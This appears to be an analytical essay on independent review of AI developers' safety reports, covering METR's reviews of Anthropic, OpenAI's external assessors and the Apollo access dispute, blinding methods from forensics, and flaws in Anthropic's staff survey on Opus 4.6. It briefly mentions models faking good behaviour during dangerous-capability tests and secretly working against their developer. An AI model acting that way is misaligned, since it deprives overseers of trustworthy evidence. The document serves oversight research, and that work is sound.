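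When a review goes ahead, the reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example because a model fakes good behaviour. Neither they nor anyone above them in their own organisation's chain of command may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. The company picks the candidates and consults its board, and since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the choice. The approval requirement makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer, though they still decide whom to propose.

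Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs to make to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The company may divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one outsider sees each section. It also expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but it doesn't promise them the test logs or monitoring records behind the report. This is a serious gap, since only such records could settle the doubt in the earlier example of the simulated networks.

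Anthropic's rules on commentary are better. Reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and ways to reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are good and whether any redacted passage bears on a disagreement. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. Anthropic calls outside review an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

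Two public rules go further in some respects. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. This requirement mainly covers testing the model, so a developer could meet it without any outsider having read the whole safety argument.

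In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Their value as second reviews will depend on whether auditors judge the safety argument or only check that a company followed its own procedures.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, in March, May, October and November. The May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers one section of a February report and explains the working arrangements in unusual detail.

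The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement. It contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team already had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions, all from an earlier review. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May.

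The process took nine weeks for one section of one report. The policy's 30-day target looks optimistic if reviewers need to raise disagreements, wait for answers and request more evidence.

METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR could have disclosed any it did make. But Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which both sides accepted because they were still piloting the process. METR said it wanted to limit future checks to redactions.

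Even an unused veto can do harm if a reviewer softens criticism to avoid it. There is little sign that METR did so, since it wrote that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. But one harsh review doesn't show how a company would treat a harsher one. The better safeguard was that METR could say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would at least have known that a review was missing if Anthropic had blocked publication.

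METR also wrote two versions of its review. One assessed the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In its summary, METR recommended the first to readers. This kept an assessment of the uncorrected report on record, without which a developer could correct a report in response to criticism and leave the public with only a review of the corrected text.

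### An acceleration study with most of the key evidence missing

METR had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis. The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for future models.

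METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

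This arrangement shows readers where the gaps are, but they still can't fill them. The passages of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation, say that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Its understanding of possible bottlenecks, such as limits on computing power or data, had changed several times as it received more detailed information. These changes are a good argument for deep access, since a team that left after three weeks might have published a different answer, and also for having someone else check the final answer.

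Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

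The point about a roadmap is strong because the best evidence of why research has sped up may be a description of the methods that sped it up, so the most informative material could also be the most useful to a competitor. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for withholding evidence about a catastrophic risk from the public. McCandlish gave both reasons together, and an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic would have removed for safety alone.

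Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, objected to this kind of reliance before the study came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims, because there are no settled methods and companies don't make standard claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. If she is right, the public needs to see the evidence because even expert readers may interpret it differently. METR's own team disagreed substantially about the acceleration estimate.

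A second outside team could read the same unredacted material and publish only whether it agreed with METR, and why, as far as confidentiality allowed. Competitors would learn little from that. It wouldn't satisfy Cotra, but the public would no longer have to rely on one organisation. Anthropic's policy would permit this, although it requires only one outside reader for each section.

The estimate also matters because the policy treats a doubling of progress as one trigger for compulsory review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold made little difference in November, because METR already had access by agreement,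 but it would matter a great deal if Anthropic stopped inviting reviewers.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October, while the acceleration study was still running, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

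Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask for redactions only in limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's architecture. METR can describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they are justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

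These terms are much better for a reviewer than terms that let a company redact anything non-public. But the company tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR, because it thinks the risk of a leak is high. An embedded evaluator may therefore have trouble judging a safety argument that depends on how a new design works. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had raised concerns that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control.

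Developers do have some reason to be careful. METR suffered two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased models, and they refer to the models by code names. This reassures developers but leaves fewer colleagues who can check a reviewer's reasoning.

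### OpenAI's assessors and the dispute over Apollo

OpenAI had tried embedding outsiders on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring system. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so a reader of the summary would have had no reliable way to tell whether a deletion was minor or major.

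In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and partly trained models.

Each organisation has a different job. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company.

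Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It can work only on agreed models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, threaten security or expose intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable.

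Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence from them, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only after OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule should keep rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say over some of the most revealing evidence an embedded reader is likely to hear.

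Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in thezvi that their access was far less than Altman had promised. The projects were short, the assessors had no access to Slack, and nobody was assigned to check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices. The METR project was also narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" as he watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access.

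The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training. TechCrunch reported his complaint on 4 December. According to Infobae, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give Apollo. Chen said that evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

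Both descriptions of the access could be true. The largest training run in OpenAI's history may contain an enormous amount of evidence and still be one part of one model's training. Access to it could help Apollo judge whether that run rewarded subversion, but Apollo would need records of internal use to tell whether other models attempted subversion while employees were using them. If the offer stays at one run, Apollo won't be able to support all four claims, however good its access to that run is.

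Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, also called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report being unable to reach a conclusion. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it isn't clear how much they disagree. N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela*, one of the latest reports on the dispute, describes no settlement, and nobody has announced a date for Apollo's final report.

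### Terms to settle before starting

A second reader should begin by listing the claims in the safety case and, next to each one, the records that could show it to be false. If the developer doesn't agree to supply the records for a claim, the reader drops that claim from the review. This protects the public from a verdict that covers more than the reader examined. With such a list, Apollo would have raised the question of internal-use records before the project began.

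Readers also need the right to choose their own samples. A developer that selects 50 transcripts may unintentionally pick unrepresentative ones, and the reader will have no way to notice. Both sides should keep a dated log of requests and answers, which protects the reader from quiet obstruction and the developer from unfair accusations of obstruction.

To talk with staff, the reader needs written permission in which the company names the people or teams involved and promises not to punish them for answering honestly. If the company wants to confirm what staff said before publication, it should have a deadline, after which the reader may report that it did not respond. These terms mainly protect employees, but they also help the reader hear about problems that were never written down.

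Before the review is published, the developer should get a fixed number of days to check it for confidential material, but no power to block it. If the developer insists on a veto during a pilot, the reader should at least be free to announce that the review exists. Both sides should agree in advance on a short list of categories of material that may be redacted. The reader should be able to mark each redaction, explain whether the conclusion depends on the redacted material, and object to the redaction. This protects the developer's secrets while letting the public see how much of the argument it has to take on trust.

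The agreement should also name the version under review and let the reader publish an assessment of that version even if the developer later corrects it. Any fee should be the same whatever the reader concludes, including when there is too little evidence to reach a verdict. Apollo Research, for example, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the agreement doesn't explicitly let the reader decline to give a verdict, the developer could cite the reader's participation as approval.

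Finally, the two sides need a delivery date that leaves the decision-makers time to ask questions before they decide on release. A late review can improve the next report, but it cannot inform that decision.

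## Reading the evidence before the developer's conclusion

The simplest protection against anchoring is to read a report's executive summary last. This takes almost no extra effort, and the developer's figure can't influence an estimate that the reader has already written down.

Trying hard to ignore the developer's figure is a poor substitute for reading the evidence first. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) argues that deliberate efforts to suppress a bias can make it worse. Experience doesn't protect people from bias either, because experts bring stronger expectations to what they see.

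### A reading order

Take the earlier example, in which a model broke into ten of 100 simulated networks and the developer concluded that it couldn't reliably break into real ones. A second reader could work in this order:

1. Write down what would change your mind. The reader might decide to reject the claim if the model would probably get into more than 20% of networks given ten attempts at each, and to accept it if repeated attempts only ever succeed on the same ten.
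2. List the ways the model could cause harm, before seeing the developer's list.
3. Judge the raw results and the design of the test, without the developer's commentary.
4. Record that judgement with a date and a range. Here it might be a success rate of 35% after ten attempts, and probably between 10% and 65%.
5. Only then read the developer's interpretation, and log every later change with the reason for it.

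The reader may well change their mind at the last step. Suppose the report mentions a second round of testing in which the model got into the same ten networks and no others. A reader who lowers their estimate from 35% to 12% is responding to new evidence that they had said in advance would matter. But if the only reason they can write down for the change is that the developer seems confident, they have probably anchored on the developer's conclusion.

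When several people share a review, each should finish the fourth step alone. If five readers privately write 5%, 8%, 10%, 40% and 60%, their disagreement is worth an afternoon of discussion. If the most senior of them opens the meeting with "about 5%", the others may never mention the higher figures. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) similarly advises reviewers to judge the remaining risk before they read the developer's assessment.

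Reading in this order has limits. Readers can become attached to their own first figure, which is one reason to treat a logged change as normal rather than as an admission of error. In the auditing experiment, working out an answer first made no detectable difference to people who already knew which side had hired them.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield, the case that the fingerprint examiners in Dror's study were told about, shows why reviewers should record their first judgement. The fullest account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

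On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag containing detonators in a van near one of the stations, and sent images of fingerprints from the investigation to other countries for help. According to the inspector general's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, FBI examiner Terry Green marked seven features on one of the prints from the bag and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. One search produced a list of 20 candidates, and Green decided that the fourth, Mayfield, had left the print.

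FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, had already told Green that the comparison looked good. He assigned the verification to John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience. Massey knew that Green had declared a match, and on 19 March he agreed. Wieners then reviewed their results and agreed too. Two other colleagues noticed features that didn't fit, but neither had time for a proper comparison, and one thinks he may have mentioned his concerns in passing.

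On 13 April the Spanish police reported that the print did not match Mayfield's. The FBI laboratory re-examined it and stood by its identification, and Wieners flew to Madrid to explain why. The Spanish examiners pointed out that the upper left part of the print didn't match. Wieners put this down to a second touch of the bag.

FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, which allowed them to hold him without charging him. His lawyers questioned the match, and the judge ordered an outside check. The lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, a former police crime-scene investigator, from three names that the FBI laboratory had recommended. On 19 May Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. That same day the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched it to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, whose finger also fitted the troublesome upper left part. The judge released Mayfield the next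 day.

Even after they had Daoud's prints, the FBI examiners did not immediately agree on whose print it was. Green still thought it was Mayfield's. Wieners soon believed it was Daoud's but kept quiet because he didn't trust his own objectivity. Stephen Meagher, a unit chief who had taken no part in the original identification, first declared the print useless for identification, then matched it to Daoud in June.

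The inspector general's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* traces the error first to bad luck. As many as ten features on Mayfield's finger were arranged much like features on Daoud's. Once Green had noticed these, he began to see others that weren't there. He charted 15 matching features, five of which corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. He also reinterpreted five of the seven features he had marked before seeing Mayfield's print, each time to fit Mayfield's print better. His original interpretation had been correct for four of those five.

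Green told investigators that he routinely ignored his first markings once he began comparing prints. So he had a partial record that could have warned him, but he was not required to explain departing from it.

The damage from the unblinded checks is harder to judge. A panel of outside fingerprint experts called the later examinations "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion, and Wieners admitted that this knowledge had biased him. The inspector general found too little evidence to say the same of Massey, who declined an interview and had left no notes. The inspector general also gave weight to Moses's reaching the same answer, because he was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues.

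Moses was independent of the FBI, so his agreement with its mistaken identification suggests that examiners could make this error without pressure from colleagues. But he also knew the FBI's conclusion when he checked it. He later said that after he found eight matching features, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

A blind examiner might also have been misled by the ten similarities, which were real, so nobody can be sure that blinding would have saved Mayfield. People can also reject an earlier answer they know about, as the Spanish examiners did. They almost certainly knew the FBI's conclusion, because Green had prepared a chart of the match for them. But anyone who treats an outsider's agreement as confirmation should first ask what the outsider had read before agreeing.

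### Hiding the answer in forensics and physics

One remedy from forensic science is linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it as a procedure in which examiners study the trace from the crime scene and note its features before they see the suspect's sample. They may then make only limited changes to their notes and must document each one. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that also sets the order of other information. Examiners receive only what is relevant to their task, starting with the evidence itself, followed by the remaining material with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant first. Dror recommends a similar order for jurors, who should hear a recording before they read its transcript, because reading the transcript first influences what they hear.

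The FBI laboratory now works similarly. In *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the inspector general found that examiners had to document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at anyone's known prints. If they later relied on a new feature, they marked it on a second photograph so that the first record stayed unchanged.

The laboratory also began blind verification for conclusions that rested on a single print. A supervisor picks an examiner from another team and gives them unmarked photographs. Under the old system only matches were sent for checking, so the second examiner knew that the first had found a match. The blind checks also cover prints that the first examiner ruled out or couldn't decide on, and examiners said they could not guess which conclusion they were checking.

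Wieners said in the original investigation that he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming a unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. By 2011, every examiner whom the inspector general's staff interviewed had been involved in at least a few such disagreements. The laboratory had also made many other changes by then, so blinding can't account for all of the increase.

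Physicists use a different method, called blind analysis, to hide the answer from the people producing it. A computer might add a secret number to the result while the team decides which data to discard and how to correct for faulty equipment. Once the team has fixed those choices, it removes the number and publishes the result, whatever it is. Without this precaution, people tend to look for mistakes only until the result looks right.

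The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, measures the magnetism of a subatomic particle. Two physicists outside the team set one of its clocks to a secret frequency, which the team learned only after finishing its analysis in 2021. It is hard to measure how much error such precautions prevent, because a team that knows the answer can't repeat the analysis as if it didn't.

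A second reader usually arrives too late to require blind analysis, but can ask whether the developer used it. Test runs often fail for mundane reasons, such as a crashed server, and someone has to decide which failures to exclude. In a blind analysis, the developer makes that decision before anyone sees how the exclusions change the score.

### How much difference blinding makes

Some studies have measured the effect of blinding second checks, though none involves AI. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only study of verification in firearms examination. The odds that two examiners disagreed were five times as high when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. If examiners disagreed in 2% of ordinary checks, they would disagree in about 9% of blind ones. The effect was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status.

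Houston's forensic laboratory hides the first examiner's conclusions from the second in about one firearms case a month, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of the first 40 cases, and agreed on an answer each time after discussion. One in five is high compared with Wieners's record of no disputes, although firearms comparisons may be harder.

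The effect in breast screening was smaller. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compares second readers of X-rays who could see the first reader's decision with others who could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. But when the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3% of women on their first screen, blinded or not. This weakens the case for applying the method to safety cases, because a developer's conclusion is nearly always an all-clear. Screening readers may already expect almost every image to be normal, so a colleague's all-clear tells them little. Even so, it would be rash to assume that the effect on AI reviewers would be close to the one in firearms examination.

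More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. The most useful evidence comes from Ulery and colleagues, who looked at cases in which a fingerprint examiner had wrongly ruled that two prints came from different people. They estimated that an independent second examiner would have contradicted 81% of these errors and repeated the other 19%.

### What a reader of AI evidence can hide

Test transcripts are the easiest material to blind. A colleague who won't be judging them can remove the model's name, the developer's labels and the grader's verdict. The reviewer might still recognize the model from its writing style, but won't know what anyone else concluded about a particular transcript.

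If the reader receives only transcripts that the developer flagged as worrying, they know the developer's answer before they start, just as FBI verifiers did. But a purely random sample can miss rare misbehaviour. If 20 transcripts out of 10,000 contain serious misbehaviour, a random 200 will include none of them about two times in three. Combining flagged and unflagged transcripts without telling the reader the proportions is better.

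The colleague could also add a few transcripts in which everyone agrees that a model misbehaved. The inspector general's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* recommended decoy prints for a similar reason, to keep verifiers from approving whatever they received. The FBI found suitable decoys difficult and slow to produce. Good decoy transcripts may be easier to find, since developers often keep records of older models' failures.

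To check graders' scores, the reader marks a sample from scratch before looking at the original scores, whether the first grader was a person or another AI model. With a staff survey, the reader can go through the individual answers before seeing the average or the company's summary, and can have names and job titles removed if they aren't relevant to the question.

Some information can't be hidden from the reader. Someone who has used a model at work for three months knows that the company released it and that nothing terrible has happened. The reader can also usually guess the general conclusion of a published risk report, because the developer has almost always judged the risk acceptable. The developer's exact figure and reasons are still worth hiding, and so are other people's reviews. An outside reader who receives an internal team's review, as METR did, can leave it unopened until the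 last step.

The reader also can't forget that the developer selected the material, and shouldn't try to, because that selection is a good reason for caution. The reader should treat the model's release differently. They can note it at the start as a possible influence, then ask before giving a verdict whether the same evidence would be enough for an unreleased model.

### When the reader needs context

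The usual objection to reading the evidence before the developer's conclusion is that people judge evidence better when they know where it came from. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this a persistent counterargument in forensic science, and it is stronger for AI. A fingerprint examiner can do much of the job with just two prints, but a reader can easily misjudge a model's behavior without context. A transcript in which a model deletes a company's backups looks alarming if the reader doesn't know that the user asked it to, and a model that does nothing harmful may look safe if the reader doesn't know that it had no tools with which to do harm.

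The best reply is to reveal the context in stages. The reader first sees what the model did, then the instructions and permissions it had, then the scoring rules and the score, and finally the developer's explanation. They log their judgement at each stage. If their alarm about the deleted backups disappears when they see the user's request, anyone can see why from the log.

Reviewers never need some kinds of context. When the Spanish police challenged the FBI's match, the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. Neither fact affected whether the fingerprints matched, but Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical without them. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* also describes Bill Thompson's mathematical model of how such information affects verdicts. If the information makes examiners readier to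 declare a match, it can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. An AI model's launch date is similarly irrelevant to whether the model is dangerous.

Thompson's reply doesn't cover context that is both relevant and biasing, such as a developer's explanation of a strange result. Staging helps because the reader has already recorded how strange the result looked, but they may still accept a weak explanation too easily. Someone also has to decide which context is relevant, and often only the developer knows enough about a test to do so. When settling the terms of the review, the reader should therefore ask for raw results, test conditions, scores and commentary in separate files.

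## Checking how the evidence was gathered: a staff survey at Anthropic

Raw results can mislead even a reader who sees them before the developer's conclusion, because people at the company decided what to ask, whom to ask and which answers to double-check. If those people hoped for a particular answer, their hopes may have shaped the data. One well-documented case is Anthropic's survey of its own staff about Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the questions and published a detailed account of the survey's problems in May 2026.

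### Why Anthropic relied on a survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low". AI models might come to do most of the research in a field such as weapons, energy or AI itself. Progress could then become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or models with dangerous goals could use new technology to do enormous damage. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and was not very close to being able to. Anthropic used AI research, the field it understood best, as an early warning for the others.

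Automated tests used to make this kind of claim easy to defend, since a model that fails tasks a junior researcher can do isn't ready to replace that researcher. lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations, so they no longer helped to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. One internal set of tests used scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects. Its designer had judged that a score under 0.6 would show that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

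A saturated test still provides evidence. If a score of 0.5 would have made Anthropic's claim more believable, a score of 0.613 should make it at least slightly less believable. When a developer treats low scores as reassuring but dismisses high scores as uninformative, its tests can only help its case. Anthropic did concede that Opus 4.6 was harder to rule out than earlier models and might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks.

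That left two main sources of evidence. Anthropic tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year. It had also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and METR describes the survey as the primary evidence for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out long tasks). Anthropic set the threshold at a probability above 50% and reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met it. Respondents said the model had plenty of "raw power" but couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities.

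This was a reasonable question. People who use a model all day see failures that tests miss. The question also used a lower threshold than the claim it was meant to support, and a model that can't replace one junior researcher is very unlikely to be able to replace the whole research staff. The problems were in how Anthropic asked the question and what it did with the answers.

METR graded each problem by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about one of the claims but does not change the conclusion. A critical issue would probably change it.

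METR rated the answer options a significant issue. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody believed the threshold was met. The answers could not distinguish 40% from 1%, so the survey could not show that the probability was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

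The wording was a minor issue. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the next safety level in its policy, and told staff that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. The phrase is balanced, but staff could easily see that a high answer might have consequences for the company. The heading above the most important question was worse. It referred to capabilities that a junior researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor people towards understating what the model could do. The size of any effect is unknown because every participant got the same version. Giving half of them a neutral heading would have allowed a rough estimate.

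METR also called the small sample a minor issue. If Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and none believed that the model met the threshold, up to 17% of all its technical staff could still have believed it did, at a 95% confidence level. But the sample wasn't random. Earlier surveys had focused on especially heavy users, and this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles to get a more representative group. That suits a survey of how much the model helps a typical employee better than one of what someone could build with the model in three months, which heavy users probably know more about. Some participants had also used earlier versions of the model for part of their work. METR asked Anthropic to use a larger sample in future and to describe what access participants had and for how long.

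People may also be unable to judge AI's effect on their own work, a problem that METR rated significant and that a larger survey might not fix. METR's doubts came from its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and were strongest about people's ability to judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used. The survey's other results give these doubts some support. Participants estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% and, according to lifearchitect, a mean of 152%. Different jobs could explain part of that range but are unlikely to explain all of it.

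### Five people who first gave a different answer

Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026), the document on the model's abilities and safety that accompanied its release, that five of the 16 respondents did not give the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant. Anthropic said they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

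Four of the five ended up with the lowest answer. The fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and included them in its statement that none of the participants believed the threshold was met. METR rated this a significant issue. It wrote that an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

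Anthropic may well have been right about what the fifth person meant. But if that person was answering a different question, they didn't answer this one, and a reader told that "none of the participants" believed something has no reason to suspect a doubtful case. "None" is also much more reassuring than "at most one", since a single employee who thinks the model could replace a junior colleague might have seen it do something the others had not.

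METR treated the messages themselves as a minor issue. An employee might find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk. That choice could make the final count too low even if every conversation was neutral and nobody felt pressured.

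### Correct changes that add up to a wrong total

In an invented example, a company asks 16 people whether a model meets some threshold. Four believe it does and 12 believe it doesn't, but the question is confusing, and a quarter of each group misreads it and gives the opposite answer.

| | Really believe yes | Really believe no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answered yes | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First answered no | 1 | 9 | 10 |

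The company is surprised by six yeses and talks to all six people. Three realise they misread the question and change their answer to no, which leaves three yeses. All three changes were correct, but the true number is four, because one of the ten people who said no should have said yes and the company did not follow up with that group.

If the company had instead rechecked only the ten people who said no, one would have switched to yes and the total would have risen to seven. Rechecking all 16 people would have given the right answer.

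Rechecking only the yes answers brought the count closer to the truth, from six, which was two too high, to three, which is one too low. But if the conversations sort out every misreading, the final count can now be too low but not too high, because nobody rechecks the people who believe yes but said no by mistake. The damage is greatest when few people hold the worrying view. If only one of the 16 believed that the model met the threshold, and the chance of misreading was still one in four, there would be a 25% chance that the company reported that nobody did.

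It isn't certain that this happened at Anthropic. The company says the question confused some of the five people it contacted, so it may have confused some of the other 11 too. But if everyone who misread it imagined something easier than Anthropic intended, their answers would all have been too high, and contacting the 11 would have changed nothing. Contacting them would have mattered if some had imagined something harder, such as replacing an experienced researcher. Some of the five also changed their minds on reflection. Anthropic never asked the 11 to reconsider, although messaging them could have settled the matter in an afternoon.

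This can happen without bad faith, since checking the surprising answers first is a natural way to use limited time. In physics, blind analysis guards against the same habit.

### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, though METR thought this was probably true. Its next objection was that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction. METR rated both gaps significant. It raised a minor issue as well. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the report left out that word and so slightly overstated what staff had ruled out.

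The original review listed five significant issues, four minor ones and no critical ones. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which helped but would not have been enough.

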